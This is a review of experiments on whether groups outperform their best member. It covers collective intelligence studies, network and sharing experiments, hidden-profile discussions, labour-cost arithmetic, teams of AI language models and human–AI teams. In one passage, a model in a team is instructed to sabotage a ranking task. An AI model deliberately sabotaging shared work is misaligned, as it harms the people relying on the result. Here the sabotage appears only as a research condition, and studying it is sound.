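A general factor compares groups with other groups, so it cannot show whether any group beats its own best member. Suppose that three groups score 60, 70 and 80 on each of two puzzles, and that each group has a member who would have scored 90 on both alone. The groups rank in the same order on both puzzles, as a general factor requires, but each scores below its best member.

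Woolley and colleagues had 63 people work alone on the second study's main test, an architectural design task. They used the results to check that intelligence predicts individual performance on the task (r = .33), but did not form nominal groups to compare with the real ones.

The weak correlation with the most intelligent member's score does not show that groups can do without a strong solver either. Intelligence tests measure general ability, and the member who scores highest may not be the best at a particular task. When Almaatouq and colleagues measured skill on room assignment itself, average skill predicted the groups' scores much better than social perceptiveness did. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also questions the eyes test, because many people score so high that the test may not distinguish between them.

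### Where group ability is consistent

A 2022 review of 21 studies by Graf-Drasch and colleagues offers a possible explanation for why some replications succeeded and others failed. It divided the studies' tasks into two kinds. Well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical problems, have a procedure that guarantees a solution, and either verifiable answers or a set of options to choose from. Ill-structured tasks, such as planning or settling a conflict, lack these features.

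Groups that did well on one well-structured task tended to do well on others. On ill-structured tasks, the review found several separate abilities, so success at planning, for example, might be a poor predictor of success at resolving a conflict. Some of the same researchers, Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, had already proposed more than one factor in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2019), which analyzed 745 teams in 13 studies.

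Hu and colleagues present the review as consistent with their result, because their groups had the largest advantage on well-structured tasks. The two findings are compatible, but the review is about whether the same groups do well from one task to the next, while the twenty-task experiment is about whether groups outperform individuals.

Someone choosing between teams for a series of formal problems could therefore learn a good deal by testing each team on a few similar problems. To choose between a team and its best member, they would also have to test the members individually.

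## Experiments on communication and the cost of time

Instead of relying on a team or its best member, a manager can have people work separately and look at one another's solutions. In the simulations of Lazer and Friedman and of Herrmann and colleagues, the speed at which solutions spread affected whether anyone found the best one. Experiments have since varied whose work human participants can see and how often.

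### Searching for oil in a network

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments for *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). In each one, 16 people looked for oil by choosing points on a map, and they could see where their neighbours in the network had drilled and what those neighbours had earned. News of a good find could reach everyone in a few steps in some networks but had to pass through many people in others.

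People who shared their finds did better on average than people who searched independently. Networks with short paths also earned more on average than networks with long ones, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's long-run result. But Herrmann and colleagues point out that the networks did not differ significantly in their chance of finding the best solution. They suspect that the map was too easy or too hard for the network to matter.

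*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports a different result. In its data-science competitions, 180 people worked in networks of 10 or 20, and each trial gave the same problem to a network that spread solutions quickly and one that spread them slowly. The slow network won every trial, and slow networks did better on both the average and the best solution. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008) may explain the disagreement. It found that networks of local cliques did better on problems that reward broad exploration, while networks with long-range links did better on problems that need less exploration.

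Payment may also affect how much people explore. *Individual vs. Group Success in Social Networks* (Mason, 2011) describes a similar game in which each player could see and copy three others. Copying benefited the individual, but the group did better if people explored. A player who copies a well worth 90 points gets 90 at once, while a new well might be worth 20. But if all 16 players copy, nobody finds the well worth 100.

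### Clusters that share facts and copy theories

Some problems require people to collect facts before they can propose a solution. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) studied both steps in networks of 16 people. Participants had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, on what target, in which country and when. They could search for a new clue once a minute, pass clues to their neighbours and see their neighbours' answers.

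The researchers varied clustering, which is how much a person's contacts are also in contact with one another. One of the two clustered networks consisted of four tightly knit groups of four with a few links between them. One of the two less clustered networks was a ring in which each person had two neighbours. The study compared 51 runs.

People in the network of four groups duplicated less work. The researchers estimated that, in a first run on one of the three problem sets, people in this network found each clue about 4.0 times, against 4.8 times in the ring. But they entered fewer different theories, about 35 against 41. Communication helps people avoid searching for facts that others have already found, but it also encourages them to copy what others believe. Among people who copied at all, those in clustered positions were more likely to copy a wrong answer.

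The network of four groups performed better overall than the ring, whose total pay per minute was about 17 per cent lower. But participants earned money for every minute they had a correct answer entered, whether they had worked it out or copied it. Total pay therefore measures how early and how widely correct answers spread, which is closer to average performance than to the best solution. The ring might do better on a problem with plenty of facts and one difficult inference.

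Shore and colleagues use clustering to reconcile Mason and Watts with Lazer and Friedman. The two studies disagree about short paths, but in both, more clustering went with less exploration. Another option is to route communication through a few central people. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* reports a murder-mystery experiment with 1,620 people, in which those in centralised networks benefited from learning from others without herding on an early wrong answer.

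### Constant, intermittent and no sharing

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied how often people saw one another's work. Participants looked for the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map (the travelling-salesman problem). They worked in sets of three and had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds on each map. Some saw the other two people's latest routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

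| | Constant sharing | Intermittent sharing | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which someone found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried by the three people | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Quality of the best route | worst | better | better |
| Average quality of all routes | better | better | worst |

Constant sharing improved the average route but made the best one worse. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose that three people have different routes, which have a 40, 25 and 20 per cent chance of being a few small changes away from the shortest route, and that each person will find those changes if they exist. If they keep working separately, the average person has a 28 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. If the other two copy the most promising route, the average rises to 40 per cent. But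 all three now succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 40 per cent.

The three people who never saw one another's routes were a nominal group, so this experiment directly compares sharing with keeping the best of three separate solutions. The best route was significantly worse when people shared constantly than when they worked separately. Groups that shared intermittently found the shortest route four percentage points more often than those that worked separately, but chance could explain the difference. Intermittent sharing gave the average person the benefit of sharing without apparently worsening the best result, but the experiment did not establish a strong group advantage.

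Bernstein and colleagues also counted how often people came close to the shortest route, with 22 or 23 of its 25 legs correct, before anyone in their set had found it. With constant sharing, people were this close in 18.5 per cent of rounds but improved their route in only 2.9 per cent of those. With intermittent sharing, the figures were 10.6 and 8.9 per cent. Multiplying each pair shows that people improved a near-perfect route in 0.5 per cent of all rounds with constant sharing and 0.9 per cent with intermittent sharing. These counts are imperfect because a set that finds the shortest route early has fewer such rounds left to count.

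Intermittent sharing helped even the person with the shortest route, who had no better route to copy. After two rounds apart, the other two routes might be longer overall but contain correct legs that the leader's route lacked. The leader could then combine parts of different people's routes, as in Lorge and Solomon's stage model. With constant sharing, the three routes were usually too similar for this.

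In further trials, participants could reload their own best route with one click. This improved the average route but reduced exploration by 20 to 30 per cent, and participants in all three conditions then found the shortest route in 38 or 39 per cent of trials. A "restore" button might likewise keep room-assignment groups close to the solutions they have already found. Offering it only at the end could avoid this.

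*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) reports that later studies mostly agree that intermittent collaboration beats continuous sharing. Bernstein and colleagues do not expect the benefit on simple problems, or on problems so rugged that part of a good solution is worthless elsewhere. Their participants also could not talk to each other. *Copy or collaborate*, a simulation study from 2025, treats copying and active collaboration as separate activities, and results from an experiment on one may not apply to the other.

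### Combining routes that people found separately

A computer can also combine people's routes without showing them to anyone. Yi, Steyvers and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Combinatorial Problems* (2012), found fragments common to many people's solutions and joined them into one complete solution. They tried this on travelling-salesman problems, finding the shortest set of links that connects a set of points, and a related memory task.

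In a small invented case, the shortest route visits nine cities in alphabetical order, from A to I and back to A. Three people each swap one pair of neighbouring cities:

| | Route | Correct legs missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A C B D E F G H I | A–B, C–D |
| Ben | A B C D F E G H I | D–E, F–G |
| Chloe | A B C D E F G I H | G–H, I–A |

Every leg of the shortest route appears in at least two of the three solutions, and every wrong leg appears in only one. Keeping the legs that a majority used therefore gives the shortest route, which none of the three had found. On a real map the most popular legs may not form a single round trip, so the method also needs a way to join them.

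The combined solutions in the experiments beat most of the individual ones, which is a weaker result than beating the best one. Anyone can measure the individual routes and keep the shortest, so combining them is worthwhile only if it produces an even shorter route.

The method will also fail if most people make the same mistake, for example by choosing a short leg that forces a long detour later. Applying it to the routes people found separately in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment would test whether people need to see one another's work. If the combined routes were as good as those from intermittent sharing, the gain would come from recombining fragments of routes, which software can do.

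### When the facts never come together

A group can hold all the facts it needs and still choose wrongly after a discussion. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment in which groups of students chose among candidates for a student office. They distributed the information so that each member's share favoured the wrong candidate, although all of it together favoured the right one. This arrangement is called a hidden profile.

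Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose between two suppliers, and every advantage counts equally. Supplier Y has two advantages, which all three know about. Supplier X has three, but each person knows a different one. Each person sees two reasons for Y and one for X, so all three initially prefer Y. If they share everything they know, they will see that X has three advantages and Y has two.

Discussion tends to favour the facts that everyone knows, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.6. A fact known to all three then comes up with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 0.94, by the same formula as Lorge and Solomon's Model A. A fact known to one person comes up with probability 0.6, and all three of X's advantages come up with probability only 0.22. The members also agree from the start, so they have little reason to keep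 looking.

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, most groups with a hidden profile failed to choose the best candidate. Groups have an unusually good chance of a strong advantage on such problems, because no member can find the right answer alone, but the result shows that discussion does not automatically pool information. A written list of every fact each member holds would remove much of the difficulty, and on a formal problem the members could then check their answer against the list.

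### Twenty Questions alone, in pairs and in fours

In the early 1950s, Donald Taylor and William Faust used Twenty Questions to measure how much time groups use as well as what they achieve. Players had to identify an object by asking questions that the experimenter answered with yes or no. Fifteen individuals, 15 pairs and 15 groups of four each worked on four objects a day for four days.

Pairs and groups of four needed fewer questions than individuals, failed less often and finished sooner. Groups of four failed less often than pairs but did not reliably need fewer questions or less time. Individuals used the least labour, measured in person-time. Pairs took more than half as long as individuals, so they used more labour. Groups of four were not reliably faster than pairs, so they used roughly twice as much labour.

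A second player can help by remembering an earlier answer or suggesting a better question. If 1,000 objects are possible, a question that splits them evenly leaves 500, while one that singles out 100 of them leaves 820 on average, because the answer is usually no. But players can ask only one question at a time, so four people cannot finish the game four times as fast as one.

Taylor and Faust compared groups with single people rather than nominal groups, so their result in questions shows only a weak advantage.

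### Waiting, taking turns and working in parallel

A group that needs everyone's vote has to wait for its slowest member on each move, who may be a different person each time. Suppose that each player takes 10 seconds over a move four times out of five and 40 seconds otherwise. A player working alone averages 16 seconds per move. A group of three has at least one slow voter nearly half the time and averages 25 seconds, while a group of six averages 32. Over 12 moves, six players who are each as fast as the solo player take more than six minutes, compared with a little over three minutes for the solo player.

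Discussion adds a different delay, because people have to take turns. In a ten-minute conversation among five people, each can speak for two minutes on average. The conversation uses 50 person-minutes, of which 40 are listening time. Some of that listening is useful, but people gain nothing from hearing a point they already understand.

In experiments by Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt around 1950, groups of five people solved problems by passing information, and they did better in a network with one person at the centre than in one where everybody could contact everybody. Shore and colleagues note that participants could use only one link at a time, so extra links made it harder to know whom to contact. In newer experiments, where people can send information to several others at once, groups usually coordinate better in denser networks.

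Parallel work is the main way for a group to save time. Imagine a ten-minute job in which two minutes of the work cannot be divided and eight can be shared equally. Each additional person adds half a minute of coordination. With *n* people, the job takes this many minutes:

*T(n) = 2 + 8/n + 0.5(n − 1)*

One person needs 10 minutes, two need 6.5 and four need 5.5. With six people the time rises to 5.8 minutes, because the extra coordination takes more time than the further division of work saves. Total person-time is lowest for one person working alone, at 10 minutes, and rises to 13 for two, 22 for four and 35 for six.

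### From elapsed time to person-time

A group of *n* people uses more labour than one person whenever it takes more than 1/*n* of that person's time. The table applies this rule to two tasks from earlier experiments, the sliding-tile puzzles of Steinbock and colleagues and the room-assignment puzzles of 2021. The sliding-tile figures are calculated for groups of two, the smallest possible size, so the true labour was at least as high as shown. The room-assignment groups had three members, and the times for that task are rounded averages.

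| Task | One person's time | Group's time | Group's person-time | Time at which the group would use no more labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sliding-tile puzzle | 24 s | 142 s | at least 284 s | 12 s |
| Hard sliding-tile puzzle | 57 s | 202 s | at least 404 s | 28.5 s |
| Simplest room assignment | about 2 min | about 2 min | about 6 min | 40 s |
| Most complex room assignment | about 6 min | about 6 min, slightly faster | about 18 min | 2 min |

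On the most complex room assignment, the group finished sooner than the average individual but used nearly three times as much labour. The jigsaw experiment gives a similar result, even though its players could work in parallel. If three people work 50 per cent faster than one, they finish an hour's work in 40 minutes and use two hours of labour. Extra members can also add labour without improving the result. On letters-to-numbers problems, groups of five needed about as many trials as groups of three, according to *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*. If their trials took equally long, the larger groups used 67 per cent more labour.

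With a deadline, only elapsed time matters. A group then suits a large job that its members can divide, such as a jigsaw or a complex room assignment. For a puzzle that allows one move at a time, a quick individual is likely to finish first. Several people can also work separately if anyone can recognise a correct solution, because they can all stop as soon as one of them finds it.

If the wage bill matters most, one person is usually the best choice, except on problems where people often get stuck. Suppose a solver needs 5 minutes after a good start and 125 after a bad one, and the two are equally likely. One person takes 65 minutes on average. Three people who work separately and stop when the first one finishes take 20 minutes on average, or 60 person-minutes, so they are faster and slightly cheaper. The saving disappears if the other two don't stop as soon as the first one finishes, or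 if their training leads all three to the same bad start.

Someone who needs the best possible answer should have several people work on the problem, but should not let them watch one another constantly. Bernstein and colleagues' experiment compared these arrangements using equal amounts of labour. A trial lasted at most 14 minutes and 10 seconds, so each set of three people used up to 42.5 person-minutes whether or not they shared routes. Sets whose members worked separately or shared intermittently found better best routes than sets whose members shared constantly. The experiment had no condition in which one person worked through 51 rounds, so it does not show whether a single persistent solver could have matched three people.

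### Do people collaborate when it pays?

In *Humans make best use of social heuristics when confronting hard problems*, Stefanelli, Imbimbo and colleagues (2018) studied when people choose to cooperate. In sessions of 12, 216 Italian students played an online game, working alone or in groups of 3, 6 or 12. The problems were games of chance, not puzzles. A player solved the easiest with a probability of 0.9 and the hardest with a probability of 0.1, so skill made no difference.

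In each of 11 rounds, players chose whether to cooperate. Cooperators who won shared their points with the whole group, and every round with at least one such win raised the group's bonus for later rounds. Players who did not cooperate could try for a private prize of 1 to 10 points, but larger prizes were harder to win. They also received the same share of the cooperators' winnings as everyone else. The researchers used a computer simulation to find the rate of cooperation that would earn the most points.

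The students cooperated more when problems were hard. They never exceeded the best rate of cooperation, though they came close to it on the hardest problems and in groups of 12. On easy problems, they fell far below it when they were alone or in small groups. *Collective Intelligence Heuristic* (Stefanelli, Imbimbo and colleagues, 2016), the first report on the experiment, adds that cooperation helped more on simple tasks, so the students cooperated more where they had less to gain from it.

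A player alone on the easiest problem earns about 54 points on average by always choosing the cooperative option, which builds up the bonus, and about 38 by always trying for the best private prize. On the hardest problem the averages are 1.65 and 1.1. A player who chooses poorly therefore earns about 16 points less on the easiest problem but only about half a point less on the hardest, so matching the best score on a hard problem is not much of an achievement. The researchers answer that people's rate of cooperation was also close to the best rate, which small payoffs alone would not produce.

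Two details make the results less certain. According to the 2016 report, players aimed to win each game, or at least to stay out of the last three places. Someone trying to outrank the others may sensibly refuse to share, even if sharing would earn more points, so the simulation's "best" rate may not have been best for the players' goal. The two reports also give different numbers of matches. The later one lists nine at each difficulty level, while the earlier one lists 18 at the easiest level and four at the hardest.

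The game leaves out most of the ways collaboration can help or hinder work on a puzzle, since players could not correct a mistake, contribute a missing step or slow one another down. Its results reflect people's willingness to share risks and rewards more than their judgement of when a group will solve a problem better than one person. To test that judgement, researchers could give people real puzzles at several levels of difficulty and let them choose whether to work alone or together. Randomly assigning other people to work alone or together would show which choice was right.

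## Teams of AI models and mixed teams of people and AI

Steinbock and colleagues described their sliding-tile study as a first step towards learning how people and AI programs might solve problems together. Researchers have since tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in teams of their own and in teams with people.

A team of different models should be compared with its strongest member. Many AI teams, however, consist of copies of one model, so no member is stronger than the rest. The fair comparison for these teams is a set of independent attempts by that model, with a majority vote or an automatic checker used to choose among them. This is the machine version of a nominal group. Five agents that talk for three rounds make about 15 calls to a model, so beating a single call proves little. Effort is easier to match than in experiments with people because software records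 every call and every token (a word or piece of a word).

### Teams of unequal models

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports on teams of four models drawn from a pool ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The members answered each question alone, discussed it for four rounds and then voted. In one condition, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 problems from each of five tests.

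| Test | Strongest single model | Team | Team that knew the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |

The paper's headline result, that teams fell short by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, compares them with the truth-wins standard in the last column. Compared with the strongest single model, teams without help were at most two points behind on four tests, a gap that chance could easily produce with 100 problems. They were 10.5 points behind on mathematics. Teams that knew who the expert was beat the strongest model on four tests, but the researchers had chosen the expert for each problem by looking at which models got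 it right, which nobody could do with a new problem.

The mathematics result is surprising, because a correct solution should be easy to demonstrate. But the weaker models may not have known enough to recognise one, and Laughlin and Ellis list that ability among the conditions for a group to adopt a correct member's answer.

To see how discussion goes wrong, Pappu and colleagues gave the NASA Moon exercise to teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and supplied one member with the experts' reasoning. The teams' ranking errors were 79 per cent larger than that member's, and 82 per cent larger when everybody knew who the expert was. In one conversation, the expert explained why a heating unit should not be ranked higher, and a teammate proposed moving it up a little as a compromise. The more often the other members proposed compromises, the further the team fell short of the expert (r =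 0.55). Teams that deferred more to the expert did better. The shortfall grew as team size increased from two to four to eight. Compromise helped when one member had been told to sabotage the ranking, because it diluted that member's advice.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams have more trouble using expertise than recognising it. That fits the Moon exercise, but on mathematics, naming the expert closed 12 points of the 16-point gap between the team and the truth-wins standard, so working out who was right seems to have been the larger problem there.

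### Discussion against repeated attempts

*Debate or Vote*, a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li, separated the effect of discussion from that of having several attempts. Five agents answered alone and then debated. A vote on their first answers served as the nominal group, and took less computation than the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, averaged the results over 14 combinations of model and test. A single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, the vote 74.7 per cent and the debate 71.5 per cent. Debate therefore seems to add 4.5 points to a single attempt, but it does about three points worse than the vote.

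A small model in *PACE* shows how a debate can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of agents is right, the expected change is:

*change in p = (1 − p)a − pb*

Accuracy rises only while *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, this threshold is 75 per cent. With these values, one round raises accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent on a hard problem and lowers it from 90 to 84 per cent on an easy one. The formula treats *a* and *b* as fixed, although agents presumably switch more readily when more of their peers disagree with them. It also doesn't account for the further harm to the vote when agents copy one another and come to share mistakes.

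In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, five debating agents all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, against 2.4 per cent for five independent attempts. Debate scored 56.7 per cent and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent attempts scored 58.1 per cent and used about 14,000, though chance could explain the difference in scores.

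The same model did very badly on a hidden profile. Each of five agents saw four facts that favoured a decoy and two of the six facts that favoured the right candidate. After debating, they chose correctly 18 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four candidates. A single agent that saw all the facts was right 92.5 per cent of the time. All five agents mentioned every fact they had that the others might lack in only 6 per cent of cases.

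*PACE* also compiles 474 comparisons from eight earlier studies. Each compares a team with either several independent attempts or a single agent with matched resources. The team did no better in 74 per cent of them and scored 4.2 points lower on average. Most of the studies in the wider audit were written by sceptics, so these figures do not show how often teams fail in general.

### Why one agent can do as well with the same effort

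A single agent can use everything it has read and worked out, while a team member has to rely partly on other agents' messages. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this in terms of information. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* the full material and *M* the messages that agents write from it, then:

*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising the material can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. This guarantees an agent an advantage only if it uses what it has perfectly. A real model may lose track of a long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when this happens.

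One study compared a single AI agent with five team designs, including debate and splitting the question into subtasks, on questions that require several linked facts. It tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In each comparison, every system had the same limit on reasoning tokens. The single agent was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every limit except the lowest, 100 tokens, at which the models hardly reasoned at all.

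Giving members different jobs did not help much either in an experiment by Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), reported in *At Equal Inference Cost*. They used one 7-billion-parameter model as a planner, a critic and an executor that carries out the actions, and tuned the instructions for this team and for a single agent using the same number of calls. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and the single agent 75.4 per cent (p = 0.80). The team had no clear lead even though it made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The critic never changed the executor's decision. A larger model might fill the roles better.

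### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four team designs with a single agent on six kinds of task. The study used up to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 families, and matched total reasoning tokens between the teams and the single agent. The table shows average success rates in per cent, some calculated from the reported percentage changes.

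| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

Choosing the best of four designs after seeing the results makes the teams look better, but it cannot explain a gain as large as the one in finance. In the finance task, one agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to look up a recipe, place the ingredients and craft the item, and each step depends on the last. Teams divided these short jobs anyway and used much of their budget on messages. The researchers rated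 the two tasks as nearly equal in complexity, so whether the parts were independent mattered more than complexity.

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The general pattern is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but the exact threshold is much less certain. It comes from dividing the estimated effect of the number of agents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, by another estimated effect. On office tasks, however, one team design gained slightly even though the single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

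A mistake by one agent can also spread to the final answer. By a measure based on the agents' written records, teams whose members never communicated amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a coordinator that checked the work by a factor of 4.4. But the teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent, and error amplification did not significantly predict performance after accounting for other features of the teams. The system joined the non-communicating agents' outputs together without a vote or a checker to pick the best, so those teams were not a proper nominal group.

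### Teams that can check their progress

The strongest evidence in favour of AI teams comes from tasks where software scores every attempt. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents a shared log for findings and failures. Each agent had to start with a different approach and could adopt another agent's only after that approach had clearly scored better.

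The first task was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games whose rules the player must discover. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents completed 8.0 per cent of games. When five agents worked independently, at least one of them completed the game 2.2 per cent of the time. About 33 independent agents would be needed to match the team. The team used roughly twice as many output tokens as the five independent agents, but independent agents would need 4.9 times the team's tokens to match its success rate. On one game, 65 per cent of the teams succeeded, while all 64 solo attempts failed.

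Park and colleagues report that the team's advantage grows towards the end of the games, where the levels are hardest. As a ratio, it rises from 1.2 for coming within five levels of the end to 3.6 for finishing, but in percentage points it falls from 11.3 to 5.8. Teams of five never completed 21 of the 25 games, so communication made no difference to the success rate on games far beyond the model's ability. It will also make little difference on games that are too easy, and Park and colleagues note that the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeds easily on this benchmark.

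In the second task, agents wrote a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The test compared 20 teams of three Sonnet 4.6 agents with 60 independent agents. Each agent had three hours, so both sides used the same number of agent-hours. The best team scored 0.945, and the best independent agent scored 0.883. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its program was slow. A second agent wrote a faster version, and a third also counted contact with the walls. This process is close to Lorge and Solomon's stage model.

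Communication did not always help. When the researchers cut each agent's budget to a fifth on two of the games, teams of five did worse than one agent with the same total budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the feedback may not reliably show which partial solution is better, pairs that communicated did no better than two independent attempts.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found similar gains with a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B. Their 12 tasks included formal proofs, structural design and making programs run faster, and each agent worked for 12 hours. A team of ten agents with a shared forum did better on average than the best of ten independent agents on eight of the 12 tasks. The best of ten such teams (100 agents in total) beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten tasks.

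To explain this, Wang and colleagues treat scores as normally distributed, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The best of *N* independent tries then averages:

*expected best = μ + σa_N*

The multiplier *a_N* grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten tries to 2.51 for a hundred. On a task of classifying the points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The model therefore predicts a score of about 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and about 92.1 for the best of ten teams, a lead of 13 per cent for the teams. Their much higher average outweighs their having fewer tries. The measured lead was 17 per cent. The model correctly predicted whether single agents or teams would do better on nine of the 12 tasks.

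One team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Agents in a large team probably settle on one approach too early, as people did in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment when they constantly saw one another's routes. The evidence on large teams is limited, though, because the researchers ran each size only one to five times.

Teams with a manager who assigned the work also did worse than independent agents on three tasks, at every budget, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. But a coordinator helped in Kim and colleagues' financial task, probably because that work needed someone to divide it and check the results, while Wang and colleagues' agents already had an automatic scorer.

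The gains from teamwork were largest on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded. In a task that required formalising a mathematical proof, the best of 100 agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working in teams helped little on tasks that were easy for the model but still clearly helped on hard ones. A stronger model can also replace a team. Qwen teams that cost as much as five GPT-5.6-sol agents outperformed them on only four of eight tasks.

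### People working with AI

The best member of a mixed team is whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

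The result depended on who was stronger. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

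In nearly all the experiments, the person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice. This is plausible but untested, because the comparison is between different tasks. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. On average, these pairs did slightly better than the better of the two working alone, but chance could explain the difference.

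*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same literature and suggests another reason for the losses. Most experiments never told people whether their answers were right, so people could not learn when to rely on the AI. Studies that provided both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice tended to show a gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone, while studies that provided only explanations tended to show a loss.

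These results are now mainly historical. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments came before today's leading language models and mostly used programs that sort cases into categories. Newer research often doesn't test the AI alone. According to *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), most of what is known comes from comparing people who use AI with people who work alone, which cannot show whether the AI would have done better by itself.

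Two studies from 2026 compared people and AI together with the better of the two alone, and their results differed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model and a standard optimisation method. They scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the person and the language model when each had only the optimisation method. The 10 per cent gain is very unlikely to be due to chance differences between participants, but it comes from only three series of customer demand. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared forecasts of how well new ventures would do. Combining the best human forecaster's predictions with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve on Gemini alone. The study combined finished forecasts, so the person and the model had no chance to correct each other.

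Whether a weaker partner can help a stronger one depends on which mistakes they share. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) sets limits on the possible gain based on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose an AI solves 90 of 100 problems and a person solves 80. If the person also fails on all ten that the AI misses, they cannot get more than 90 right by choosing between their answers. If their errors are independent, at least one will be right on about 98. A program that can check answers would let the pair keep nearly all of that gain. Without one, the person has to recognise the few cases in which the AI is wrong.
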